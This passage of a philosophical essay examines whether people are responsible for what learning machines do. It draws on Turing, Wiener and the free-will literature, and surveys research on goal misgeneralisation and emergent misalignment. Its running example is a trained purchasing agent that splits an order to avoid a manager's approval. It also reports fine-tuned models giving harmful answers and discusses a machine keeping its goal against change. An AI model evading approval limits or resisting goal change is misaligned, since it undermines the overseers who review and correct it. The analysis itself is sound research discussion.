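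Step 4 depends on an aims reading, which concerns the purposes the machine serves. This reading holds for the draughts program, whose only purpose was to win at draughts. It holds less clearly for Version B. The firm supplied the aim of buying chairs within a budget, but nobody there wanted an order that escaped review. If avoiding the manager counts as a subsidiary aim, Samuel's view requires it to follow from rules that a programmer specified. Part of the dispute is whether modern training supplies such rules.

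| System | People's work caused the output | People wrote its content | People could foresee it | Its aims came from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (table of rules) | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the table and the supplier list | Yes |
| Lovelace's engine | Yes | The procedure, not the numbers | Only by doing the calculation | Yes |
| Random Darknet Shopper | Yes, along with chance and the sellers' listings | The procedure, not the choice of item | The kind of purchase, not the item | Yes |
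| Samuel's draughts program | Yes, along with its opponents' moves | The features and the learning rule, not the final weights | That it might improve, but not each move | Yes |
| Version B (trained agent) | Yes, along with the suppliers' offers | The request and the policy, not the split | Perhaps the kind of behaviour | The purchase, yes; avoiding review, disputed |

Only the causal reading is undisputed for all five systems, and it is too weak to support step 5. A steelworker's labour helps cause a car crash, and a teacher's lessons help cause a former pupil's fraud, but we blame neither of them. The causal reading also does not help a court decide who pays, because the developer of Version B's model, the firm that installed it and the employee who typed the request all helped to cause the order.

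Even if people supply a machine's aims, it does not follow that they are at fault for what it does. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to get to the airport supplies the aim, but is not normally to blame if the driver speeds. Samuel would object that the driver has a will and a machine does not. That may be a reason not to blame the machine, but it does not show that the passenger is at fault.

Blame is much easier to establish where people wrote the content or could have foreseen it. If an employee adds a row to Version A's table that makes it split large orders, the split is that employee's doing. Foresight matters under the control condition because it gives people a chance to prevent the harm. But for a program that learns, step 3 fails or holds only in part if it is read as a claim about authorship or foresight. The argument looks sound because one can accept step 3 as a claim about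 causation and then rely on it in step 5 as though it were about authorship or foresight.

Legal liability, however, need not depend on blame. The keeper of a dog may have to pay for its bite even if nobody trained it to bite. Under a similar rule for machines, the owner of a learning system would be liable even if the slogan were true only in its causal reading, because the liability would rest on the rule rather than the slogan. The conclusion in step 6 may therefore be right about who should pay, but the argument doesn't establish it.

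### Turing on surprise

Turing responded to Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never do anything really new, ten years before Samuel revived it. He replied that nobody can be certain his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He thought it more useful to consider the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage was the same at two points, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result.

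Turing expected his critic to object that his surprise at what a machine did came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised by a man or a book takes just as much of a creative act. The reply is fair, but the critic has a point. Surprise depends on what the observer knows, so it does not show that the machine originated anything, any more than a die does when its roll surprises someone.

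Turing's examples do count against the foresight reading, however, which is the more relevant one for responsibility. Whether a programmer can be blamed for an output depends on what he could have anticipated, not on whether the machine deserves credit. But these particular surprises would make a poor excuse. Turing admitted to working in a "hurried, slipshod fashion, taking risks", and a court might well call that negligence. A programmer who could have avoided a surprise by checking a voltage has a weaker excuse than one whose surprise no reasonable amount of checking would have prevented.

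Turing also gave an example where checking more carefully would not be enough. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to an untried number. The challenge was for outsiders, since Turing had written the program and could have traced each answer.

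Turing attributed the belief that machines cannot surprise us to a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Working out consequences takes effort and can produce knowledge nobody had before. The fallacy makes it tempting to conclude that because the program determines the output, the programmer knew what the output would be.

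### Turing on learning machines

Surprise was only part of Turing's answer to Lovelace. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that understanding his answer requires understanding the importance of learning machines. Turing proposed to write a program as simple as a child's mind and then educate it, partly with reward and punishment signals. The machine would be built so that it was likely to repeat whatever preceded a reward and unlikely to repeat whatever preceded a punishment. He taught one such machine a few things, but thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

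Turing saw that the idea of a learning machine seems paradoxical, because rules that completely describe how a machine will react, whatever happens to it, should not be able to change. He answered that those rules stay fixed, and that learning changes only less ambitious rules with temporary validity. He invited readers to draw a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The men who drafted it in 1787 laid down how to amend it, but few of them would have expected the 1920 amendment that gave women the vote.

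The parallel applies to step 2. Samuel was right that the draughts program revised its weights by a rule he had specified, but it does not follow that he specified the weights, any more than the drafters of 1787 specified votes for women. A defender of the argument can answer that the fixed rule and the machine's inputs together still determine the result. That is true, but this answer again relies on the causal reading.

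Turing thought that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computation, by contrast, the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Good wrote that we tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. This criterion has the same drawback as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's definition of autonomy, because a judgement would stop being one as soon as somebody worked out the logic.

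Turing's qualification about prediction implies that ignorance of a mechanism doesn't establish that the behaviour was unforeseeable. A schoolteacher who knows nothing about neurons may still know which pupil is likely to cheat, and a developer who cannot read a model's internal values may know from testing that it tends to get round approval limits.

### Wiener on control

Wiener conceded more to the slogan than Samuel's reply suggests. He wrote that it may well be impossible in principle to make a machine whose behaviour we could not sooner or later understand. But he objected that if a machine acts much faster than people can follow, they may understand what it did only long after it has finished, when criticism is useless. He compared this with a driver who senses the danger only after the car has hit the wall.

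On this view, the power to stop a machine gives a person control only if they also know in time that it needs stopping. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could halt production on any day, but he went bankrupt making bottles he couldn't sell before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier.

The draughts program is a weak example of a machine escaping its maker's control. Wiener wrote that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker, but a maker can lose a game to a program without losing control of it. Samuel could stop play between moves, change the weights or switch the computer off, and nothing depended on who won. At most, the program shows that a maker may be unable to predict or match what the machine does. The loss of control comes from the other conditions Wiener describes, which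 are speed, irrevocable action and missing information. Understanding a program may therefore be unnecessary for controlling it if it is slow, and insufficient if it is fast.

Samuel also missed Wiener's point about magic when he remarked that a machine is not a genie. Wiener retold "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. He thought the magic in such tales was dangerous because it grants exactly what was asked for. The bottle factory likewise pursues the aim its owner gave it, so the aims reading can hold even when a machine ruins the person who gave it its aim.

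Wiener still left room for human responsibility. He argued that if we use a machine we cannot interrupt effectively, we had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. This places the human decision before the machine starts. The owner of the bottle factory may have had no real chance to prevent the loss once production was under way, but he chose to start a process he could not monitor. We can criticise that choice without supposing that he wrote or foresaw what followed, or that the factory had a will.

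### Analytical truths and the proofs of 2026

Lovelace's claim that the engine could not anticipate analytical truths is easier to test than her remark about originating things. Her condition in *Note F* was that people know the series of operations to go through. A machine that proved a theorem nobody knew how to prove would do more than that condition allows.

AI systems did this repeatedly in 2026. In May, according to Quanta Magazine, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians had not anticipated the result, though they improved on it within weeks.

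On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, due to Subhash Khot, implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than the standard method gives, so probably no efficient algorithm can do so. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At that point people had understood hardly any of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the text much like the writing of someone on psychedelics, and said that it introduced a completely new construction.

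The authorship reading is plainly false here, because nobody knew the proof and so nobody could have written it into the system. Specialists struggled to follow it even once they had it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone result of their own before the rumoured AI proof appeared. They would have had little reason to hurry if the machine could only make available what people already knew. The Lean certificate also supports Wiener's point about time, because people could know the proof was correct before they understood it.

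People had anticipated some of these truths, though not the proofs. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture which implies that quantum computers have no very large advantage on a broad class of problems. An AI system proved it in November 2026, and Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, noted that his prediction had been right. A sceptic can fairly say that people supplied both the question and a correct guess at the answer, but for the unit distance problem, where people also supplied the question, their guess was wrong.

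The question also did not fix the content of the answer. On 23 November both Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in the 1970s. It holds that computing the permanent of a grid of numbers takes far larger circuits than computing a similar quantity, the determinant. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, although people had posed the same problem in both cases, the two proofs give different minimum circuit sizes for an n-by-n grid. The minimum grows roughly as the exponential of (log n)^(4/3) in Anthropic's proof and as the exponential of (log n)^(5/4) in OpenAI's, which is the weaker result.

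Even experts had trouble predicting the pace of AI progress. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes a dinner in November where somebody asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was still several years away. He advised against being sure. The next morning, he writes, he woke to the news that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove a generalised version, with 17.4 million lines of Lean.

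Human mathematicians, like these systems, learn from earlier human work and reason from axioms people wrote. A sceptic who denies on those grounds that the systems' proofs are original would also have to deny that Moshkovitz and Khot have produced original work.

Lovelace may nevertheless have been right about the machine she was describing, given the methods then known for using it. Turing noted that the Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed and a suitable program it could have imitated any digital computer. Her claim therefore fails as a limit on what such machines can do in principle, though she had no evidence of this in 1843. She also allowed that the engine might influence science indirectly, by throwing new light on its subjects, and this has happened too. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson describes mathematicians who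 built a further counterexample almost entirely by themselves, after getting the idea from the AI result on unit distances.

These systems settled conjectures that people wanted settled, and they found something new without having to choose their own purpose. The Unique Games proof contains a construction that no mathematician had thought of, but the proof is also what OpenAI was looking for. An original method is therefore not evidence that a system has aims of its own.

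## Whether goals set by others rule out autonomy

A sceptic can accept that a system surprises its makers and still deny that it governs itself, because other people gave it its aims. *Machine Intentions* describes the intuition behind this view, which is that an artefact's design completely determines its purpose, so a Mars rover's actions only extend the agency of its builders. The purchasing agent that split the chair order may have found its own method, but the firm wanted the chairs, and any tendency to avoid managers came from training.

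The sceptic's case is strongest when it rests on others having set an AI system's goals, because it then doesn't require anyone to have written or foreseen the system's behaviour. But it assumes that an agent lacks personal autonomy if its aims came from outside.

### The parity reply

The standard reply is that people did not choose their basic aims either. Hakli and Mäkelä write in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that human beings are what they are because of their genes, upbringing and chance influences from their surroundings. If aims that come from outside ruled out autonomy, no person would be autonomous. The origin of a machine's aims is therefore not enough to rule out its autonomy, though this does not prove that any machine is autonomous.

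Samuel's remark about magic and illusion is an answer to this reply. As quoted in Today in Science History, he says that anyone who rejects magic would have to believe that "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's". He evidently expected readers to find that absurd.

But this assumes that a mechanical process cannot amount to a will. Compatibilists, who think people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do, reject that assumption, so they can accept that human actions are mechanical without concluding that the will is an illusion. Samuel's answer therefore works only against people who already think compatibilism is false. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

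### People made to order

The main challenge to compatibilism comes from stories about people whom somebody else has designed or manipulated, which puts them in much the same position as a trained machine. The philosopher Derk Pereboom tells four. In each, Professor Plum kills a person named White for personal advantage, and the decision meets the usual compatibilist conditions for free action, as a summary from IEET, a technology think tank, explains. The cases differ in what lies behind the decision:

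1. Neuroscientists act directly on Plum's brain, making his reasoning more selfish just before he decides.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and have left him alone since.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

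Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next matters enough to change the verdict, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine the decision in all four cases.

In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of the universe and its deterministic laws, so she can work out which zygote to create in a woman to bring the event about. The zygote grows into Ernie, a self-controlled adult who deliberates rationally and causes the event by doing what he judges best. The first premise is that Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible. The second is that, as far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, his origin does not differ significantly from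 that of any ordinary person in a deterministic universe. If both are true, nobody in such a universe acts freely.

Schlosser notes in *Manipulation and the zygote argument* that many philosophers consider this the strongest argument of its type. Ernie also resembles an AI system more than Plum in Case 1 does. Diana did not override an earlier Ernie who had other plans, just as a developer who trains a model from scratch does not override an earlier agent.

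Some compatibilists take a "hard line" and insist that the manipulated person may be free. McKenna (2014) defends this reply to Pereboom in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, although it means resisting an attractive intuition. John Martin Fischer argues similarly about Ernie in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. He replaces Diana with an ordinary couple who conceive a child intending that he will perform the act thirty years later. Their intention seems irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible. If Fischer is right, a developer's purpose in building a system does not alone settle whether the system governs itself.

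Others take a "soft line". Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that they hold the agent responsible in some of the cases but not in others, because in some the agent fails to meet a further condition that compatibilists can accept. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) takes this line on Case 1, arguing that direct manipulation prevents Plum from acting intentionally at all. That argument does not cover Case 2, where the programming ended long before the killing. Case 2 is the better comparison for an AI system that runs without its developers.

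Schlosser rejects Mele's second premise. One possible reason to reject it is that Diana planned this very act, whereas nobody plans what an ordinary baby will do at thirty. That reason would count against the autonomy of a system built to perform one particular act, but not against that of Version B, the trained purchasing agent, when it split the order, because nobody planned the split.

Mickelson offers another diagnosis, that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself in the way freedom requires, not because of deterministic laws. This comes closest to the sceptic's complaint about machines, but Mickelson concludes that free will is impossible for anyone. A sceptic who relies on this diagnosis has to accept the conclusion about human beings that Samuel thought absurd.

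### Reflection and history

Many compatibilists think that what an agent can do with a desire matters more than where the desire came from. On Harry Frankfurt's coherentist account, autonomy depends only on whether a person wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. Gerald Dworkin, whom Hakli and Mäkelä quote, requires an ability to reflect critically on one's desires and either identify with them or change them in light of higher-order values. A machine that could do this would satisfy Dworkin's condition even if engineers had supplied all its initial desires.

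Mele thinks autonomy also depends on how a person came to have her values. In one of his examples, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but, after years of reflection, values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who remove Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works like Ann and fully approves of her new life on reflection. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now psychologically alike in every relevant way.

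Mele argues that Beth's new values are compelled. A value is compelled only if the agent cannot shed it, meaning that her psychology prevents her from voluntarily doing anything that would let her remove or greatly weaken it. An agent does not authentically hold a compelled value unless she arranged the compulsion herself. Mele extends this to values an agent had before she had any control over her mental life. If a devil created someone with values she could not shed, those would be compelled too.

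Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even if engineers could one day build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, it would not be responsible for what it did, because it would need a built-in objective, such as a reward function, to do or learn anything. Learning could make its behaviour unpredictable even to its designers, but the objective guiding that learning would still come from them, and the robot could not get rid of it.

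This is a better argument than the claim that people program machines, but the parity reply still partly applies. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that compulsion need not come from another agent. Evolution could therefore compel values too, and babies are born with an aversion to pain that few adults can lose. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with killing and ends up a peace activist. Yet he presumably relied on some capacity for sympathy that he did not choose. The contrast then depends on how much of its outlook an agent can revise, and machines might become better at this. Hakli and Mäkelä present the argument as support for a common intuition and do not claim to have settled the matter.

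The argument also assumes that a robot's reward function is one of its desires. Developers often use rewards only during training, and what the finished model pursues is a separate question.

Philosophers who agree that an agent's history matters disagree about how. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer argues for a positive historical condition in place of Mele's negative one. A negative condition rules out certain events in the agent's past, such as brainwashing, while a positive condition requires that something did happen, such as the agent coming to treat her way of making decisions as her own. A newly switched-on machine might meet a negative condition but could not yet have met a positive one.

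### Whether a machine could change its final goal

Hakli and Mäkelä, citing Willem Haselager, say that the engineering sense of autonomy is not relevant to moral responsibility, which typically requires something like the capacity to choose one's goals and act freely. Totschnig similarly says in *Fully autonomous AI* that a fully autonomous agent chooses its own goal or principle of action, so an agent with a fixed, predetermined goal does not qualify.

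Many writers on the long-term risks of AI think a rational machine could never meet this standard. A machine whose final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible would evaluate every option by that goal, including the option of adopting a different one. It would keep its goal, because changing it would lead to fewer paper clips.

Totschnig replies that this relies on questionable assumptions about goals and values. A machine with a general understanding of the world might revise its idea of what a paper clip is, for instance by asking whether a bent wire is still a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip. It might also ask what makes a goal worth pursuing, and drop its goal if it found no value in it. Totschnig claims only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone can build one today.

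Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees that machines may change their goals, but for more practical reasons. No agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly, so it may change its own goal by mistake. Designers also have reasons to build systems that do not simply maximise one quantity, for example because calculating the best action takes too long. Such a system might change its goal deliberately.

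Dennis doubts, however, that an agent needs to be able to change its final goal. An AI system whose permanent aim was to serve humanity could start making paper clips, decide there were enough, and move on to something else. Dennis finds it unclear that such a system would have only weak autonomy. Similarly, we would not normally say that a woman who devotes her life to justice lacks autonomy because she never gives up that goal.

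Segerdahl (2022) worries more generally that people in this debate project a human self-image onto future AI, and even treat finding the right image to project as their goal. Totschnig's argument is vulnerable to this objection. People sometimes reconsider what they live for when they understand more about the world, but an artificial system might understand just as much without reconsidering its goals.

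### Free will as the best explanation

List avoids most of these disputes by requiring less of a system. On his account, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent (it acts towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires), has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. He holds that we should attribute these features to a system when doing so explains its behaviour better than other explanations do.

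An agent has causal control only if its intention makes the difference to what it does. List's example is raising an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. The arm would have stayed down without the intention, and it would still have gone up with the same intention in slightly different circumstances.

Alternative possibilities seem harder to find in a deterministic computer. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description, and that free will requires open options only at the level where a system is described as an agent. The exact state of every circuit in Version B may allow only one next state. But a description of Version B as an agent that wants 500 chairs and knows the approval policy leaves open whether it will wait for the manager or split the order.

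List rejects the sceptic's premise. Judges who hold someone responsible for a crime or a broken contract do not require the person to have controlled everything that formed their character. If they did, nobody could be legally responsible. List also doesn't think it matters that many systems act only when prompted, and compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

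According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela applied List's conditions to two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone. In his paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela argues that the only viable way to explain their behaviour is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this functional free will and does not claim that the agents are conscious or can alter physical chains of cause and effect.

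One objection is that this makes free will depend on our ignorance. List denies free will to a thermostat and a simple chess computer because we can explain them well without mentioning choice. Better tools might let researchers explain Voyager that way too. List can reply that a successful explanation in terms of choice is only evidence of free will, so the researchers would have discovered that Voyager never had it. But then any present verdict, including Martela's, is provisional.

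In *Choice Paralysis*, MacBride (2023) challenges List on the grounds that the facts may not settle exactly what an agent believes or wants, a problem known as the indeterminacy of intentional content. In the chair order, for example, if nothing settles whether Version B wanted to avoid the manager or merely to order in hundreds, it is hard to say which intention controlled the purchase.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, cites studies in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. These studies are good evidence about the ordinary concept of free will, but List deliberately uses a less demanding one that doesn't require consciousness. His concept also requires less than personal autonomy does, because an agent can meet all three of his conditions without reflecting on its aims.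 List thinks companies can have free will in this sense.

### Consequences for the law

List and Martela both say that free will is not enough for moral responsibility. List says that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. Martela nevertheless suggests that responsibility may move from developers to AI agents. Nothing in the three conditions for free will supports such a transfer, since two people can be responsible for the same harm. A parent who hands a teenager a loaded gun, for example, is not excused by the teenager's free will.

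If AI systems lack personal autonomy, as the sceptic holds, there is little reason to blame them or to give them the rights that protect self-government in people. Their makers would not automatically be to blame, either. Diana is answerable for what Ernie does because she knew what he would do and created him for that purpose. The firm that installed Version B didn't know about the split or want it, so a case against the firm would need another basis, such as carelessness or a rule that makes owners pay even when they are not at fault.

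Goals set by others do not rule out operational autonomy because, as Totschnig points out, engineers who call a machine autonomous already assume that it has a set purpose. Wheeler likewise holds that a self-driving car takes over decisions from a human driver, even though it is not a moral agent anyone could blame. A court can therefore accept everything the sceptic says about goals set by others and still need to know whether anyone was supervising the car, or whether a manager saw the five orders before they went out.

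## How trained systems come to do what nobody specified

A trained system will sometimes act in ways that appear in none of the instructions, examples or objectives people gave it, wherever its aims come from. This happens because training shapes its behaviour on a limited set of examples, and the system then has to respond to cases outside that set.

### From examples to weights

Developers start by choosing an architecture, a formula with many adjustable values called weights. Each setting of the weights gives a different function from inputs to outputs, so the architecture determines which functions the system could learn. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos calls this part of a learning method "representation". The other two parts are "evaluation", which scores the candidate functions, and "optimisation", which searches for one with a good score.

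In the simplest case, developers supply n examples, each pairing an input x with the output y they want. They then run a program that looks for weights, written θ, that make the average loss small:

average loss = (1/n) × [L(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + L(f_θ(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f_θ(x₁) is the system's output for the first input, and the loss L is a number that is larger the further this output is from the wanted one. The program usually starts with random weights. It works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. People write this program, but they don't choose the weights it ends up with.

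Language models go through several rounds of training. In the first, x is a stretch of text and y is the word or word fragment that comes next. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which people or other programs score what the model does and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

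Some developers also write principles for a model to follow. A principle such as "respect approval limits" affects the weights only indirectly, through sample answers that follow it or graders who score answers against it. Developers can put the principle in the model's instructions too, but there it is one more input, and the weights determine how the model responds to it.

The formula for average loss includes only the n examples. It doesn't specify what the system should do with any other input, and there are always far more of those. Domingos points out that a spam filter that checks for each of 100,000 dictionary words has 2^100,000 possible inputs.

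Developers test for this on examples held back from training, but these usually come from the same source as the training examples, so they tend to have the same gaps. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed, with examples from medical imaging, language processing and other fields, that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data but behave very differently in real use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) attributes this to the training objective, which averages over data of one kind and so does not determine performance on other kinds.

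### Sixteen ways to obey twelve instructions

Suppose a firm trains a system to approve or refuse purchases using four yes-or-no facts about each order: whether the supplier is approved, whether the price is within budget, whether a manager has agreed, and whether the order is urgent. These facts give 2^4 = 16 possible cases. The firm's records cover 12 and leave four open, because nobody has ever submitted an urgent order without a manager's agreement. In the 12 recorded cases, the firm bought whenever the supplier was approved, the price was within budget and a manager had agreed, and refused otherwise.

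The system can answer "buy" or "refuse" in each of the four missing cases, so 2^4 = 16 functions match every record but differ elsewhere. The table shows three of them.

| Urgent order, no manager's agreement | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved supplier, within budget | Refuse | Buy | Buy |
| Approved supplier, over budget | Refuse | Refuse | Buy |
| Unapproved supplier, within budget | Refuse | Refuse | Buy |
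| Unapproved supplier, over budget | Refuse | Refuse | Buy |

Function 1 always requires a manager's agreement. Function 2 accepts urgency instead, which is a reasonable guess about how offices work. Function 3 is absurd, but it also fits all 12 instructions. All 16 functions have an average loss of exactly zero on the records, so the formula does not favor any of them. A thousand more records of the same 12 kinds would not change that. One record of an urgent order that the firm refused because no manager had agreed to it would cut the candidates to eight.

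If each of the 16 functions were equally likely to be the one the firm wanted, any method of guessing would get two of the four missing cases right on average. *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* states more generally that the average error over all such functions is 0.5 whatever the learning algorithm. Domingos makes the same point with 100 yes-or-no facts and a million examples, where no method beats flipping a coin on the remaining cases without further assumptions.

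Real systems do much better than this because the functions people care about are not a random selection. For instance, similar cases usually have similar answers, so a learning method that favours functions with this property will often be right. But the method's built-in biases then determine its answers in cases the training data leave open, and those biases may not match what its users want.

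Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, worked out one such preference. They imagined a network learning majority voting among three voters, with each vote written as +1 for or −1 against. The correct formula is:

majority = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

Suppose the first two voters never both vote against in the training data. Another formula then fits that data perfectly:

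learned = (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

The second formula multiplies at most two votes together, while the first multiplies three. Abbe and colleagues proved that certain simple networks settle on the formula with the least weight on such higher-order products, and their experiments found the same tendency in one version of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. If the first two voters now vote against and the third votes in favour, the correct formula gives −1 but the learned one gives +1, so under the learned formula the motion passes with one vote for and two against.

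People chose the network and the training method, but nobody decided that a minority should win. Someone who knew this result could have predicted the mistake, so an outcome can be foreseeable even if nobody specified it.

### Deterministic but unspecified

Each of the 16 purchasing functions is deterministic, since it always gives the same answer in the same case. The firm could print the trained system's answers as a 16-row table like the table of rules that Version A follows in the chair example, except that nobody at the firm gave the answers in four of the rows.

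Whether people specified an output depends on what they decided beforehand, not on whether the system would repeat it. Training can also be deterministic. With the same data in the same order, the same starting weights and suitably controlled hardware, it produces the same final weights every time. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that when two settings of the weights both fit the training data, the one that training reaches may depend on random effects such as the starting weights. Developers can fix these effects with an arbitrary number called a seed. A developer who picks 200 instead of 100 may get a system that behaves differently, but has not thereby decided how it should behave.

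A court that asks only whether the software was deterministic will learn little about who decided what it did, because an expert might reproduce a harmful output exactly without finding anyone who chose it.

### Wrong objectives and wrong goals

Unwanted behaviour can arise in two ways that are easy to confuse. In specification gaming, the system does well by the stated objective, but that objective failed to capture what its author wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective may be good, but the system learns a different goal that matched it during training, and competently pursues that goal in situations where the two differ. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple test: a system that is gaming its specification scores highly on the training reward, while one that is pursuing a misgeneralised goal scores poorly.

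Either failure could explain why Version B, the trained agent, split the order for 500 chairs. If its developers scored practice purchases only on price, quantity and delivery, splitting the order would have earned full marks, and the objective was at fault. If they instead marked it down whenever it avoided a required approval, but had it practise only on buying single machines, which cannot be split into smaller orders, the objective was sound but the practice was too narrow to teach the agent what the approval rule was for.

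Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

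The reward was correct throughout, since the agent got points only for the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same result in every training level, just as Functions 1 and 2 agree on all 12 records. When the researchers made the end wall permeable in a further test, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, so it was apparently not aiming for the wall either.

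A later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why success rates alone can mislead. Its agent, trained on 100,000 generated levels, collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent did not seek out the coin and may have done slightly better only because it was good at staying alive.

These are small agents in toy games, but they show that an agent can pursue a goal its makers never gave it, even when they specified the objective correctly. Preventing this can take little effort. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. So a developer who knows about the problem, and can guess which features always occur together in the training data, may have little excuse for leaving them that way.

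### From insecure code to unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on one narrow task changed its behaviour on many unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

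Most answers were not misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 questions registered in advance. The 6% better indicates how common the effect was, because the team picked the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour.

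*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls in the experiment. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. The second control is more informative because the code was just as bad and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. One explanation is that the original model learned something like "the assistant is the kind of character who harms people without telling them", as well as how to write bad code.

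OpenAI researchers soon found the same effect with other training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The models became broadly misaligned, while models trained on correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect. In their tests, further training on just 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely.

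Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) makes the finding look less universal. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it with both seeds they used, and three others showed it with only one. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of seven cases, stopping training early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of that skill.

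The educational control now looks weaker too. When Nadaf repeated it on a much smaller model, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the expected result. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 did become misaligned after the educational training if the test questions contained cues from that training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

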